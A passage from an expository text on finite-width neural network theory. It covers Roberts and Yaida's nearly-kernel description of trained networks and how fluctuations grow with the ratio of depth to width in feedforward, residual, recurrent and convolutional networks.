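Write $\tilde k$ for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $c_\alpha=\sum_\beta(\tilde k^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\,y_\beta$ for the usual coefficients of kernel regression. If we solve for the parameters directly, without gradient descent, the prediction to first order in ε is

$$f(x)=\sum_\alpha k(x,x_\alpha)\,c_\alpha+\frac12\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big[\mu(x;x_\alpha,x_\beta)\big]_\perp c_\alpha c_\beta .$$

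The bracket with the subscript ⊥ is shorthand for a subtraction:

$$\big[T(x)\big]_\perp=T(x)-\sum_{\gamma,\delta}k(x,x_\gamma)\,(\tilde k^{-1})_{\gamma\delta}\,T(x_\delta).$$

We extend the values of *T* at the training inputs to *x* by kernel regression and subtract the result from *T*(*x*). This makes the correction zero at every training input, so it changes predictions only at other inputs. In the second version of the example, where ψ = 1 at both inputs, the subtraction halves the correction.

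Roberts and Yaida call this a nearly-kernel method. As with ordinary kernel regression, the user has to keep the whole training set to make predictions. But the prediction is no longer linear in the training outputs, because the correction contains products of pairs of training outputs. In the first version of the example, a training output of 1 gives a test prediction of 0.55, while −1 gives −0.45. The linear model gives 0.5 and −0.5.

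The kernel itself now depends on the data. The inner product of the effective features after training is

$$k^{\rm E}(x,x')=k(x,x')+\sum_\alpha\big[\mu(x;x',x_\alpha)+\mu(x';x,x_\alpha)\big]c_\alpha .$$

In the example, the kernel between the test and training inputs rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the label is 1 and falls to 0.4 when it is −1, even though the inputs are the same in both cases. Roberts and Yaida also define a trained kernel, the average of the initial and final kernels. Kernel regression with this average, 0.55 for label 1 and 0.45 for label −1, gives the two predictions above.

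### Why the training algorithm matters

If a model has only one parameter, fitting one training example leaves no freedom in choosing it, so every algorithm that fits the example gives the same answer. With two parameters, different algorithms can give different answers. Let ε = 0.1 and let both parameters start at 0. The output is $\theta_1+0.1\,\theta_1\theta_2$ at the training input, where the correct value is 1, and $\theta_2$ at the test input.

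Without the product term, the training example never changes $\theta_2$, and every algorithm predicts 0 at the test input. The product term makes the derivative of the training output with respect to $\theta_2$ equal to $0.1\,\theta_1$. This derivative is zero at the start and grows as the model learns $\theta_1$, so later steps of gradient descent change $\theta_2$. The size of that change depends on how much error is left by then, which depends on the learning rate. The table follows from Roberts and Yaida's formula for gradient descent, to first order in ε.

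| Learning rate | Test prediction |
|---|---|
| Very small | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.100 |

At a learning rate of 1, the first step fits the example exactly, leaving no error to change $\theta_2$. At 1.5, each step overshoots, reversing the sign of the error and halving its size. All four runs fit the training example.

All such runs end at the same function in a linear model because its features are fixed. The quadratic model's features change during training, so the result depends on the path. The trained kernel does not remove this dependence. In the two-parameter example, the average of the initial and final kernels gives 0.05, which matches gradient descent with very small steps but not the other three runs.

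### Training the network itself

A network close to its starting weights resembles the quadratic model. The first derivatives of its output with respect to the weights act as the features, and the second derivatives act as the meta features. The NTK and the dNTK correspond to the kernel and the meta kernel. The architecture and the random starting weights determine these functions, so they are random rather than designed by hand.

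In a finite network with several outputs, one output's training errors influence another output's predictions. Roberts and Yaida call this wiring, and the simplest quadratic model does not have it.

The quadratic model also omits part of the order-1/*n* effect. The ddNTKs, which describe how the dNTK changes, have averages of the same order as the dNTK's joint cumulant with the output. A consistent theory must therefore include the third derivatives of *f*, which makes the model cubic and lets its meta features change too.

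The cubic term matters for the ensemble's average because of a symmetry. Flipping the signs of the output layer's weights and biases turns a network that learns *y* into one that learns −*y*, and both starting points are equally likely. The average prediction must therefore change sign when *y* does. An asymmetry like that between 0.55 and −0.45 can occur in one network but cancels in the average. At order 1/*n*, the dNTK contributes only a term linear in *y* to the average, through its correlation with the initial output. The first nonlinear dependence on the training outputs is cubic and comes from the ddNTKs.

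To solve the training dynamics, Roberts and Yaida expand a single gradient step in the learning rate. With $\Delta_\alpha=f(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha$ for the current errors, the change in a single output is

$$-\eta\sum_\alpha\Theta(x,x_\alpha)\Delta_\alpha+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\mathrm d\Theta(x;x_\alpha,x_\beta)\Delta_\alpha\Delta_\beta-\frac{\eta^3}{6}\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\mathrm{dd_I}\Theta(x;x_\alpha,x_\beta,x_\gamma)\Delta_\alpha\Delta_\beta\Delta_\gamma .$$

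The next term would be of order $1/n^2$. The NTK needs a similar equation up to $\eta^2$, and the dNTK needs one up to $\eta$. The ddNTKs stay constant at order $1/n$. The result is a set of coupled nonlinear equations.

Roberts and Yaida solve them in two stages. First they set the dNTK and the ddNTKs to zero. The NTK then keeps its initial value, so each step multiplies the vector of training errors by the same matrix, $1-\eta\tilde\Theta$. The errors shrink exponentially if the learning rate is small enough. This is the frozen-kernel solution, computed with the particular network's initial NTK rather than the infinite-width one.

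The second stage adds the correction to the output. This correction is of order $1/n$, so its product with the dNTK or a ddNTK is of order $1/n^2$ and can be dropped. Any error that multiplies one of these tensors can therefore be replaced by the error from the frozen-kernel solution, which is a known function of time. This gives the dNTK at every step, then the NTK and finally the output, each as a sum of geometric series. The larger the initial errors, the more the NTK changes. Up to second-order terms, the corrected training errors also vanish at the end of training, but slightly more slowly than the frozen-kernel errors.

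*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) derives the change in the NTK by a similar route, starting from a random network of large but finite width. With the kernel frozen, the errors are exponentials in time, so the change in the NTK is an integral over exponentials, which is easiest to write in terms of the eigenvectors of the initial NTK. The derivation covers changes during training but not the difference between the initial kernel and its infinite-width limit.

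### The corrected prediction, term by term

The final formula is simplest for an idealised algorithm with two steps. The first is a Newton step, which would fit the training set exactly if the network's features were fixed. Because they are not, the step leaves training errors of order 1/*n*, and a second, much smaller step removes them. For a network with one output, the trained function is

$$f^\star(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_\alpha\Theta(x,x_\alpha)c_\alpha+\frac12\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big[\mathrm d\Theta(x;x_\alpha,x_\beta)\big]_\perp c_\alpha c_\beta+\frac16\sum_{\alpha,\beta,\gamma}\big[\mathrm{dd_I}\Theta(x;x_\alpha,x_\beta,x_\gamma)\big]_\perp c_\alpha c_\beta c_\gamma ,$$

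where $c_\alpha=\sum_\beta(\tilde\Theta^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\big(y_\beta-f_0(x_\beta)\big)$, and the brackets subtract as before, with the NTK as the kernel.

The first term, $f_0$, is the output before training, whose distribution is only nearly Gaussian at finite width. The second term is kernel regression on the initial errors with the network's own NTK. This term includes the effects of how the kernel varies between initialisations and how its mean shifts. It includes no representation learning, since a network with fixed features would have this term too.

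Representation learning first appears in the dNTK term, which is quadratic in the initial errors and describes how the features change as the parameters move. The last term is cubic in the errors and accounts for the change in the second derivatives. In a fully connected network at critical initialisation, the contributions of both terms relative to the NTK are proportional to *L*/*n*.

The quantities on the right-hand side are all properties of the network before training, so their joint statistics at initialisation determine the distribution of trained networks to order 1/*n*.

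The two-step algorithm is impractical for large training sets, so they also solve ordinary gradient descent. The first two terms are the same, but the coefficients of the others change and some new combinations appear. For a single training input $x_1$ with $\lambda=\Theta(x_1,x_1)$, the part of the correction that comes from the initial dNTK becomes

$$c_1^2\left(\frac12\big[\mathrm d\Theta(x;x_1,x_1)\big]_\perp+\frac{1-\eta\lambda}{2-\eta\lambda}\big[\mathrm d\Theta(x_1;x,x_1)\big]_\perp\right).$$

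The subtraction in the second bracket again acts on *x*. At ηλ = 1 the second term vanishes and the result agrees with the two-step algorithm. For very small steps the coefficient of the second term is 1/2, which is the factor behind the table of learning rates above.

With more examples, the coefficients become arrays that depend on the algorithm and on the NTK between training inputs. Roberts and Yaida call them algorithm projectors. There are six, two for the dNTK and four for the ddNTKs, and they contain all the dependence on the algorithm at this order. The network's architecture determines the tensors that the projectors multiply. The formula therefore separates the architecture's contribution to a prediction from the optimiser's, at least for the algorithms they solve.

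### Why the solution excludes ReLU networks

The expansion in the learning rate assumes that a small step changes the output smoothly. Roberts and Yaida show how this fails for a single ReLU neuron with output σ(*x* + *b*), where only the bias *b* is trainable. Suppose *x* + *b* = 0.1 and the error is 1. A learning rate of 0.05 lowers the output to 0.05, as the Taylor series predicts. For a learning rate of 0.2, the series predicts −0.1, but the neuron switches off and the output stops at 0. The size of the change then no longer depends on the learning rate, and no finite number of terms in the series can reproduce it.

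The same problem appears in the recursions for the ddNTKs, which contain the average of the squared second derivative of σ. This average is infinite when σ has a kink, so the solution covers linear networks and smooth activation functions such as tanh and the GeLU, but not the ReLU. ReLU networks also have a nonzero dNTK and learn representations at finite width, but a quantitative account of how they do so is missing.

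It is also unclear how fast the effect shrinks in ReLU networks. Roberts and Yaida report that in their measurements the normalised change in the NTK falls as about $1/\sqrt n$, while Lee and colleagues found roughly $1/n$ in 2019.

### What has been checked

The published derivation is detailed enough for a reader to repeat, except that Roberts and Yaida give only the results for the ddNTKs. They left the plots of their numerical checks out of the book because anyone can easily repeat the checks. That is a fair argument about the algebra, but it is less convincing for the trained prediction. The main uncertainty there is how wide a network must be for a given amount of data before the formula becomes accurate, and published plots would have helped to reduce it.

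No one seems to have published an independent test of the theory's full prediction for trained networks. The closest check is by Dyer and Gur-Ari, whose experiments confirmed their predictions for how the NTK evolves. This supports the part of the theory that accounts for representation learning, but it does not test predictions on new inputs.

The numerical tests by Guillen and colleagues do not fill this gap, since they stop at initialisation.

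### Does the theory work best where least is learned?

In an online discussion of Roberts and Yaida's book, one admirer suggested that the formula for a trained network might help in interpreting networks. If a trained network is equivalent to a regression on learned features, those effective features might be more natural to study than individual neurons. The admirer also noted that there are as many effective features as weights.

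A critic objected that the expansion is most accurate near the kernel limit, where networks learn features the least, so the theory gains predictive power only to the extent that the network learns less. The critic also argued that a network that gets worse as it widens probably has a badly chosen parametrisation, since other parametrisations allow feature learning even at infinite width.

Roberts answered that the parametrisation in the book is close to what practitioners use, and that finite-width networks learn features under either one. The alternative parametrisation is also much harder to analyse, because its interactions are strong and the methods that give the trained solution do not apply.

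Yaida and Roberts then replied together to the main objection. They accepted that a smaller ratio of depth to width means less representation learning. But many practical networks, from simple fully connected ones to the language model GPT-3, seem to work well at ratios of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. The first-order theory leaves out terms of the order of the ratio squared, so they expect it to be fairly accurate for such networks. A larger ratio also increases the differences between networks that start from different random weights. They therefore expect an intermediate ratio to work best, and their estimate of it is in the range where the expansion still holds.

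This resolves the worry about cutting off the series better than it resolves the critic's objection. At a depth-to-width ratio of 0.01, with coefficients of order 1, learned features would change predictions by about 1%. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the change in the kernel accounted for the network's whole advantage, which was far larger than 1%. The coefficients could be large, since the correction sums over pairs and triples of training examples, but then a small ratio no longer guarantees that the neglected terms are small. The critic's objection therefore matters for networks that owe much of their performance to learned features, but it matters less when the theory is used only as a solvable account of how features begin to change and why the result depends on the optimiser.

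## How depth decides when the expansion fails

The ratio of depth to width enters the theory because layers multiply each other's fluctuations. In a critical ReLU network without biases, each hidden layer multiplies the variance $\widehat K$ by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/*n*. If the mean of $\widehat K$ is 1, then after *H* hidden layers

$$\mathbb E[\widehat K^2]=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{H}\approx e^{5H/n}.$$

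The first-order theory replaces this with 1 + 5*H*/*n*. The table compares the two at a width of 100.

| Hidden layers | Exact | To first order in 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 4.32 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 131 | 6.00 |

A network with 100 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons gives 1.65, almost the same as one with 10 layers of 100. The value depends on *H*/*n*, which in a deep network is practically the same as the depth-to-width ratio *r* = *L*/*n*. In terms of *r*, the series begins 1 + 5*r* + 12.5*r*², so the second correction is 2.5*r* times the first. The second correction is therefore 2.5% of the first at *r* = 0.01 and 25% at *r* = 0.1, and the two are equal at *r* = 0.4.

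The first-order expansion becomes inaccurate at smaller *r* for higher moments. The mean of $\widehat K^p$ is about $e^{5rp(p-1)/2}$, so at *r* = 0.1 the fourth moment is about 20, while the first-order estimate is 4. At this ratio, a first-order theory can therefore describe the usual spread of signals fairly well but badly underestimate the rare large ones.

### The typical network and the average one

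Since $\widehat K$ is a product of independent factors, its logarithm is a sum of independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies to that sum. If depth and width go to infinity together at a fixed ratio *r*, then

$$\log\widehat K\;\to\;\mathcal N\!\left(-\frac{5r}{2},\;5r\right).$$

A variable whose logarithm is Gaussian has a log-normal distribution. The mean of the logarithm is negative even though each factor averages 1, because a decrease in a factor lowers the logarithm more than an equal increase raises it. For example, factors of 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75.

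At *r* = 1 the median of $\widehat K$ is about 0.08, but its mean is still 1. Only 13% of networks have a signal above the mean, and half of the mean comes from the 1.3% of networks in which $\widehat K$ is larger than 12. A theory of the ensemble's average is then of little use for describing a single trained network.

Critical initialisation cannot correct this, because it holds the mean constant. In a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, raising $C_W$ from 2 to about 2.05 would bring the median back to 1 but increase the mean to about 12.

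Linear networks behave the same way, but with smaller constants. *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for them. For one input, it reduces to a Gaussian logarithm with mean −*r* and variance 2*r*. The 2 here and the earlier 5 are the one-layer variances given above, multiplied by *n*.

In *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, Hayou and Yang (2023) drew 10,000 random ReLU networks with 500 layers and recorded the value of one neuron in the last layer. The histogram was close to a Gaussian when the width was 10,000 (a depth-to-width ratio of *r* = 0.05), but had heavy tails when the width was 500 (*r* = 1). Taking the width to infinity before the depth gives a Gaussian limit, so the order of the two limits matters for these networks.

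The Gaussian limit still holds as depth grows if *L*/*n* goes to zero, at least for networks with a proven bound of order *L*/*n*. Such bounds exist for ReLU and linear networks with Gaussian weights, and Celli proves one for bounded activation functions with non-Gaussian weights, for one input and a suitable range of variances.

### The tangent kernel of a deep network

The squared derivatives that add up to the NTK contain a similar product of one random factor per layer, so the NTK should fluctuate in a similar way. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in a critical ReLU network

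$$\frac{\mathbb E\big[\Theta(x,x)^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\Theta(x,x)\big]^2}\simeq e^{5L/n},$$

where ≃ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that do not depend on depth or width. The weights need not be Gaussian, only symmetric with a finite fourth moment. If the layers have different widths, the sum of their inverse widths takes the place of *L*/*n*, as it does for $\widehat K$.

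Because its constants are unspecified, the theorem is imprecise when the ratio of depth to width is small. At those ratios it is consistent with both a nearly deterministic kernel and one that fluctuates by half its mean, so the layer recursions are a better guide. The theorem is more useful at larger ratios, where the exponential outgrows any constant. Hanin and Nica conclude that if depth and width go to infinity together, the NTK does not converge to a fixed kernel, however many parameters the network has.

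They also calculated how much the first gradient step on a single example changes the kernel on average. For an input whose components have a typical size of 1, the relative change per unit of learning rate is of order

$$\frac{L^2}{n}\,e^{5L/n}.$$

The headline version also divides by the input dimension, which corresponds to inputs of length 1. At fixed depth, this is the 1/*n* scaling from the earlier sections. One power of *L* matters less than it seems to, because the mean NTK grows in proportion to *L*. The largest stable learning rate therefore shrinks as 1/*L*, and a step of that size changes the kernel by a relative amount of order *L*/*n* when *L*/*n* is small.

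A larger ratio thus brings more change in the kernel and more randomness. Hanin and Nica had shown in earlier work that gradient-based training of fully connected ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless *L*/*n* is fairly small. They therefore conjectured a regime of "weak feature learning", in which depth and width are both large and their ratio is small but not zero. Such a network would be stable enough to train and still flexible enough to learn features from its data.

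### Three regimes

Roberts and Yaida classify networks by *r*. As *r* goes to zero, neurons stop interacting and the infinite-width limit describes the network fairly well. They regard such networks as not really deep, however many layers they have. When *r* is small but not zero, neurons interact weakly, the network learns representations, and the first-order theory should be accurate. When *r* is much larger than 1, the interactions are strong, and networks from the same ensemble differ so much that no simple description of the ensemble applies to any one of them. They do not expect such networks to be useful in practice.

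The boundaries are gradual and depend on the activation function. In a critical network without biases, the relative variance of $\widehat K$ is ν*r* to first order, where ν is 5 for ReLU, 2 for a linear network and 2/3 for tanh. A tanh network can therefore be about seven times as deep as a ReLU network of the same width before its $\widehat K$ fluctuates as much.

OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3 in 2020. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so *r* is about 0.008. A plain ReLU network with that ratio would have a relative variance of 4% in $\widehat K$, well within the range of the first-order theory. The comparison is rough because each layer of GPT-3 contains several weight matrices in sequence, which would raise the ratio, and because the model also has skip connections and layer normalization, which change how fluctuations build up.

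Some networks in the research literature have much larger depth-to-width ratios. The random tanh networks in which Schoenholz and colleagues measured gradients had a ratio of 0.8. For a critical tanh network, ν*r* would then be about 0.5, so the finite-size deviations they saw near the critical point are unsurprising.

### Is there an optimal ratio?

Roberts and Yaida also try to calculate the best ratio, using mutual information as their criterion. Mutual information measures how much we learn on average about one set of random variables by observing another. The neurons of a layer are independent at infinite width, so the mutual information between two sets of them is zero, but at finite width it is positive because the neurons share $\widehat K$.

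For two groups of *m* output neurons each, at a single input, they find

$$I\approx\frac{m^2}{8}(\nu r)^2-\frac{m^2(10+3m)}{24}(\nu r)^3 .$$

The first term grows with depth and the second eventually overtakes it, so the expression has a maximum. If the two groups together make up all $n_L$ outputs, the maximum is at

$$r^\star=\frac{4}{(20+3n_L)\,\nu}.$$

With ten outputs, as for handwritten digits, the estimates are as follows.

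| Activation function | ν | Optimal ratio | Depth at width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 0.016 | 16 |
| Linear | 2 | 0.04 | 40 |
| tanh | 2/3 | 0.12 | 120 |

The assumptions behind these sensible-looking networks are strong. The calculation describes an untrained network at one input, and it assumes that dependence between neurons before training is a sign of good performance afterwards. Roberts and Yaida justify this by intuition and by analogy with unsupervised learning methods, which look for patterns in unlabelled data and sometimes maximise a mutual information. The formula also depends heavily on the number of outputs. For a ReLU classifier with 1,000 classes and a width of 1,000, it gives a depth of about a quarter of a layer.

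Truncating the series is a more serious problem. At the maximum, the second term is already two thirds as large as the first, so there is little reason to expect the omitted terms to be small. Roberts and Yaida argue that the estimate is justified as long as ν*r*\* is small, but the terms also grow with the number of neurons in each group.

For ReLU networks we can check this against the log-normal law. The outputs at one input have only $\widehat K$ in common, so one group gives information about the other only through $\widehat K$. Their mutual information increases as $\widehat K$ varies more across the ensemble, and it grows without bound as the ratio goes to infinity. With ten outputs, the truncated formula reaches its maximum of about 0.007 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms) at *r* = 0.016. At *r* = 0.1 the log-normal law gives at least 0.14 nats, about twenty times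 that maximum.

In this case, the maximum comes from cutting off the series. The ratio *r*\* is better read as a rough estimate of where the expansion of the mutual information fails. An intermediate depth may well be best in practice, since fluctuations grow with depth, but this calculation doesn't determine which one.

### Residual connections

Very deep networks in practice almost always have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Roberts and Yaida analyse a fully connected version,

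$$z^{(\ell+1)}=\gamma\,z^{(\ell)}+b^{(\ell+1)}+W^{(\ell+1)}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a ReLU network, the critical weight variance becomes $C_W=2(1-\gamma^2)$, and ν falls from 5 to

$$\nu(\gamma)=(1-\gamma^2)(5-\gamma^2).$$

At γ² = 0.9 this is 0.41, so the network can be twelve times as deep for the same fluctuations. In practice γ is usually 1, which leaves no positive critical value of $C_W$. Every layer then adds to the signal, which grows exponentially with depth without some other correction.

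Roberts and Yaida use ν(γ) in their formula for the optimal ratio and conclude that residual connections raise this ratio, which would explain why such connections make very deep networks trainable. By the same criterion, residual connections harm networks that are shallower than the optimum without them. This claim about shallower networks depends entirely on the mutual-information argument. The claim about very deep networks has better support, because residual connections slow the growth of fluctuations whether or not that argument holds.

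With γ fixed below 1, fluctuations still grow in proportion to *L*/*n*. Hayou and Yang remove the growth altogether. They keep γ = 1 and divide each layer's contribution by the square root of the depth:

$$z^{(\ell+1)}=z^{(\ell)}+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\,W^{(\ell+1)}\sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),$$

with ReLU neurons and weights of variance 1/*n*. The average squared signal now grows by a factor of 1 + 1/(2*L*) per layer. Over the whole network this comes to $\sqrt e$, or about 1.65, however many layers there are.

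Each layer also changes the squared signal by a random relative amount with a variance of about 2/(*Ln*). Over *L* layers, these variances add up to about 2/*n*, so the correction no longer depends on depth. At a width and depth of 500, the variance is 0.004, compared with 5 for $\log\widehat K$ in the plain ReLU network.

Hayou and Yang proved that the width and depth limits commute in this network, so the covariances are the same whether the width goes to infinity first, the depth does, or both do together. The preactivations are Gaussian in the limit. The proof is unusual because it first takes the depth to infinity at fixed width, where the layers become a continuous random process, and then takes the width to infinity. The result justifies the common practice in residual network theory of calculating at infinite width and applying the answer to networks that are about as deep as they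 are wide.

The scaling also keeps the representations of different inputs from becoming nearly identical. At infinite width, the correlation between two orthogonal inputs rises from 0 to only about 0.14 for any large depth. In a plain ReLU network, it would be above 0.99 after 100 layers.

A residual connection alone doesn't guarantee this. Hayou and Yang cite an earlier result that one type of residual network, whose contributions are large enough to make the output blow up, has a log-normal output when depth and width grow together. A sequel, *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), extends the positive result to a general class of scaled residual networks and shows that the limits do not commute if we shrink the main branch instead. Shrinking it makes each layer's direct contribution fade exponentially with depth, so the network behaves much like a plain one.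 This agrees with Roberts and Yaida's formula, in which a fixed γ below 1 leaves corrections of order *L*/*n*.

These results describe networks before training. Work on parametrisations that learn features at infinite width addresses how learning rates should scale with depth.

### Shaping the activation function

Another remedy leaves the architecture alone and makes the activation function closer to a straight line as the network gets deeper. Mufan Li, Mihai Nica and Daniel Roy analysed this in 2022. In the version that Hayou and Yang describe, the activation function is

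$$\sigma_L(z)=z+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

In a network of 100 layers, this activation function has slope 1.1 for positive inputs and 1 for negative ones. Each layer is almost linear, but the small bends add up to a nonlinear function over the whole network.

Shaping keeps inputs from merging. At infinite width, the correlation between two inputs follows the same equation as in the scaled residual network, so orthogonal inputs again end with a correlation of about 0.14. But shaping doesn't remove the fluctuations. If depth and width grow together, the correlation converges to a random variable instead of a fixed number, so it differs between networks from the same ensemble.

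Shaping makes each layer nearly linear, which lowers ν from 5, its value for a ReLU layer, to close to 2. This slows the growth of the fluctuations but doesn't stop it. The scaled residual network avoids the growth because most of the signal bypasses the random weights at every layer. Both designs keep different inputs distinguishable, but only the residual one makes the infinite-width calculation reliable when a network is as deep as it is wide.

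### Recurrent networks fail sooner

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and applies the same weight matrix at every step, so the number of steps acts as its depth. Linear recurrences are again used in models of long sequences, where they need less computation than transformers. In the simplest case, the network receives a single input $x$ and multiplies it by $W$ at each step, so its state after $k$ steps is $W^k x$.

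Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, found the exact average squared signal at any width. The weights are independent complex Gaussians of variance 1/*n*, the usual choice for keeping the signal constant at infinite width. With the initial signal scaled to 1, the average after *k* steps is

$$\frac{A-B}{(k+1)(k+2)\,n^{k+1}},$$

where *A* is the product of the *k* + 2 whole numbers counting up from *n* (*n*, *n* + 1 and so on), and *B* is the product of the *k* + 2 whole numbers counting down from *n*.

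Her proof expands the average into pairings of weights, as in the loop-counting argument for linear networks. Because every step uses the same matrix, a weight can also pair with one from a different step. Each set of pairings corresponds to a permutation, and counting the cycles of certain permutations gives the formula.

If *k* grows as $c\sqrt n$, the signal approaches $(2/c^2)\sinh(c^2/2)$. The table compares this limit with the exact value at a width of 100.

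| Steps | *c* | Exact signal | Large-width formula | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1 |
| 30 | 3 | 9.15 | 10.0 | 1 |

The infinite-width value is therefore accurate while the number of steps $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. It begins to fail around $\sqrt n$, and beyond that the signal explodes, at first roughly as $(n/k^2)\,e^{k^2/2n}$. Increasing the width from 100 neurons to 10,000 only delays nine- or tenfold amplification from 30 steps to 300, which is still short for a model meant to process long sequences.

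In a feedforward ReLU or linear network at critical initialisation, the average squared signal stays at 1 and only its spread grows with depth. The average stays fixed because each layer has its own independent weight matrix, which stretches different directions, and the stretches average out. A network that reuses one matrix stretches the same directions at every step, so the part of the signal along them keeps growing.

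Expanding the exact formula in 1/*n* shows that the average signal has no correction of order 1/*n*, so a first-order expansion would not reveal when the limit fails. The first correction is about $k^4/(24n^2)$, which is small until *k* approaches $\sqrt n$. The order of the first correction in 1/*n* is therefore a poor guide to when the limit fails, unless we also know how the correction grows with depth.

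Gradients that flow backward through the recurrence obey the same formula. Real weights amplify the signal at least as much as complex ones, and in simulations they amplify it more. Seleznova also simulated recurrences with ReLU neurons, for which there is no theory yet. The signals in these recurrences grew even faster than in the linear case, while those in feedforward networks with a new matrix at each step stayed close to 1. These results are for untrained networks, and many modern recurrent models draw their initial weights from other distributions.

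Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, had earlier suggested that recurrent and feedforward networks share the same scale. They used quantum field theory to treat both kinds of network, expanding in the number of steps or layers divided by the width. They found corrections to the depth over which information survives, but no shift in the critical point. However, their expansion is valid only for weight variances below the critical value, and it breaks down as the variance approaches that value. Seleznova's result is for the critical variance of a linear network, so the two results do not conflict.

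### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network also reuses weights, but across image positions rather than layers. Its natural width is the number of channels *C*, which suggests that the relevant ratio is *L*/*C*. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, tested this numerically on tanh networks with 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels. The task was to tell airplanes from frogs in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels.

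They measured the spread of the NTK before training as

$$D_0=\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}-1,$$

which is the ratio from Hanin and Nica's theorem minus its infinite-width value. Each estimate used 1,000 random networks for each of 16 images. At critical initialisation, networks with different numbers of channels fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against *L*/*C*, provided that *L* and *C* were large enough. There the ratio does govern the spread.

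Away from criticality, the ratio *L*/*C* alone does not determine the spread. In the ordered phase, where inputs merge with depth, the spread stayed small at every ratio. The recursions for fully connected networks would suggest this, because below criticality each layer damps the fluctuations from earlier layers, so only the last few layers matter and extra depth adds almost nothing. In the chaotic phase, the spread grew with *L*/*C*, but networks with different numbers of channels followed different curves. Fully connected networks in the same tests shared one curve even in the chaotic phase, so the difference between curves seems to come from the convolutional architecture.

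Matveev and colleagues then trained the networks with full-batch gradient descent on 2,048 images, using three random starts per configuration. They measured how far the NTK matrix had rotated by the end of training, ignoring changes in its overall size. Rotation generally increased with *L*/*C*. At critical initialisation, however, networks with different numbers of channels followed different curves, although their initial spread had followed a single curve. *L*/*C* alone is therefore not enough to predict how much the kernel changes during training.

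The two effects are easiest to tell apart in the ordered phase, where extra depth at 256 channels increased the rotation tenfold but hardly changed the initial spread. A kernel that is nearly the same for every random start can therefore still change a great deal during training. Part of the rotation may simply come from longer training, since deep ordered networks take more steps to reach the same error, and some of the deepest did not train at all.

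The comparison with fully connected networks also shows that the spread is a poor measure of learning across architectures. At critical or chaotic initialisation, the kernels of the convolutional networks rotated considerably more than those of fully connected networks with the same initial spread. The convolutional networks' test accuracy stayed near 90% almost everywhere, while that of the fully connected networks fell with depth at critical initialisation and dropped to chance in the chaotic phase. Matveev and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and one easy task with at most 32 layers cannot establish what happens when depth and channels both go to infinity. The results are still good evidence against using one ratio for both the randomness of the kernel and its change in training.

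### More inputs, less room

The results for $\widehat K$ concern one input at a time. With many inputs, even a very small depth-to-width ratio may not be small enough. Li and colleagues studied the covariance matrix of the last hidden layer's signals at *m* inputs in a deep linear network. For a fixed number of inputs, with depth and width going to infinity at ratio *r*, the logarithm of the matrix's determinant changes by a Gaussian amount with mean

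$$-\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\,r .$$

The determinant is the product of *m* eigenvalues, so the average logarithm of an eigenvalue drops by $(m+1)r/2$. With one input the drop is *r*, as before, but with 100 inputs it is about 50*r*. The network stretches some combinations of the inputs and shrinks others, and the eigenvalues become more unequal as the number of inputs grows.

When Li and colleagues also let the number of inputs *m* go to infinity, the eigenvalue distribution depends on depth, number of inputs and width only through $Lm/n$. They do this after taking depth and width to infinity, so the theorem does not directly cover all three growing at once.

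One of their simulations used 5 layers of 10,000 neurons and 200 orthogonal inputs of equal length. At infinite width, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. The depth-to-width ratio is only 0.0005, but $Lm/n$ is 0.1, and at that value their limiting distribution of eigenvalues runs from about 0.50 to 1.80.

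## When training examples are as numerous as neurons

The number of inputs matters even more once a network has to fit them. Each training example shifts the hidden layers a little, and many small shifts can add up to a large one, even in a network that looks wide enough for a first-order theory. Most work on this problem uses the Bayesian setting. Below, *P* is the number of training examples, *H* is the number of hidden layers, and *n* is the width of each layer.

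### How the targets reach the hidden layers

If we fix the hidden layers, the outputs at the training inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\widehat K$, which is now a *P* × *P* matrix. Suppose the observed targets *y* also contain noise of variance *T*. Up to a constant, their log-probability is

$$-\frac12\,y^\top(\widehat K+T)^{-1}y-\frac12\log\det(\widehat K+T).$$

Bayesian learning gives more weight to hidden layers for which this number is high. The first term favours kernels under which targets like *y* are probable, and the second penalises kernels that spread their probability over too many other targets.

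In a wide network, $\widehat K$ stays close to the NNGP kernel *K*, so we can expand in the difference. For any quantity *O* that depends only on the hidden layers, the average after learning is

$$\langle O\rangle\approx\mathbb E[O]+\frac12\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(c_\alpha c_\beta-(\Gamma^{-1})_{\alpha\beta}\Big)\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(O,\widehat K_{\alpha\beta}\big),\qquad \Gamma=K+T,\quad c=\Gamma^{-1}y .$$

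The covariance is taken before training and has size 1/*n*. The targets enter only through the coefficients *c*, which are the same as in ordinary kernel regression.

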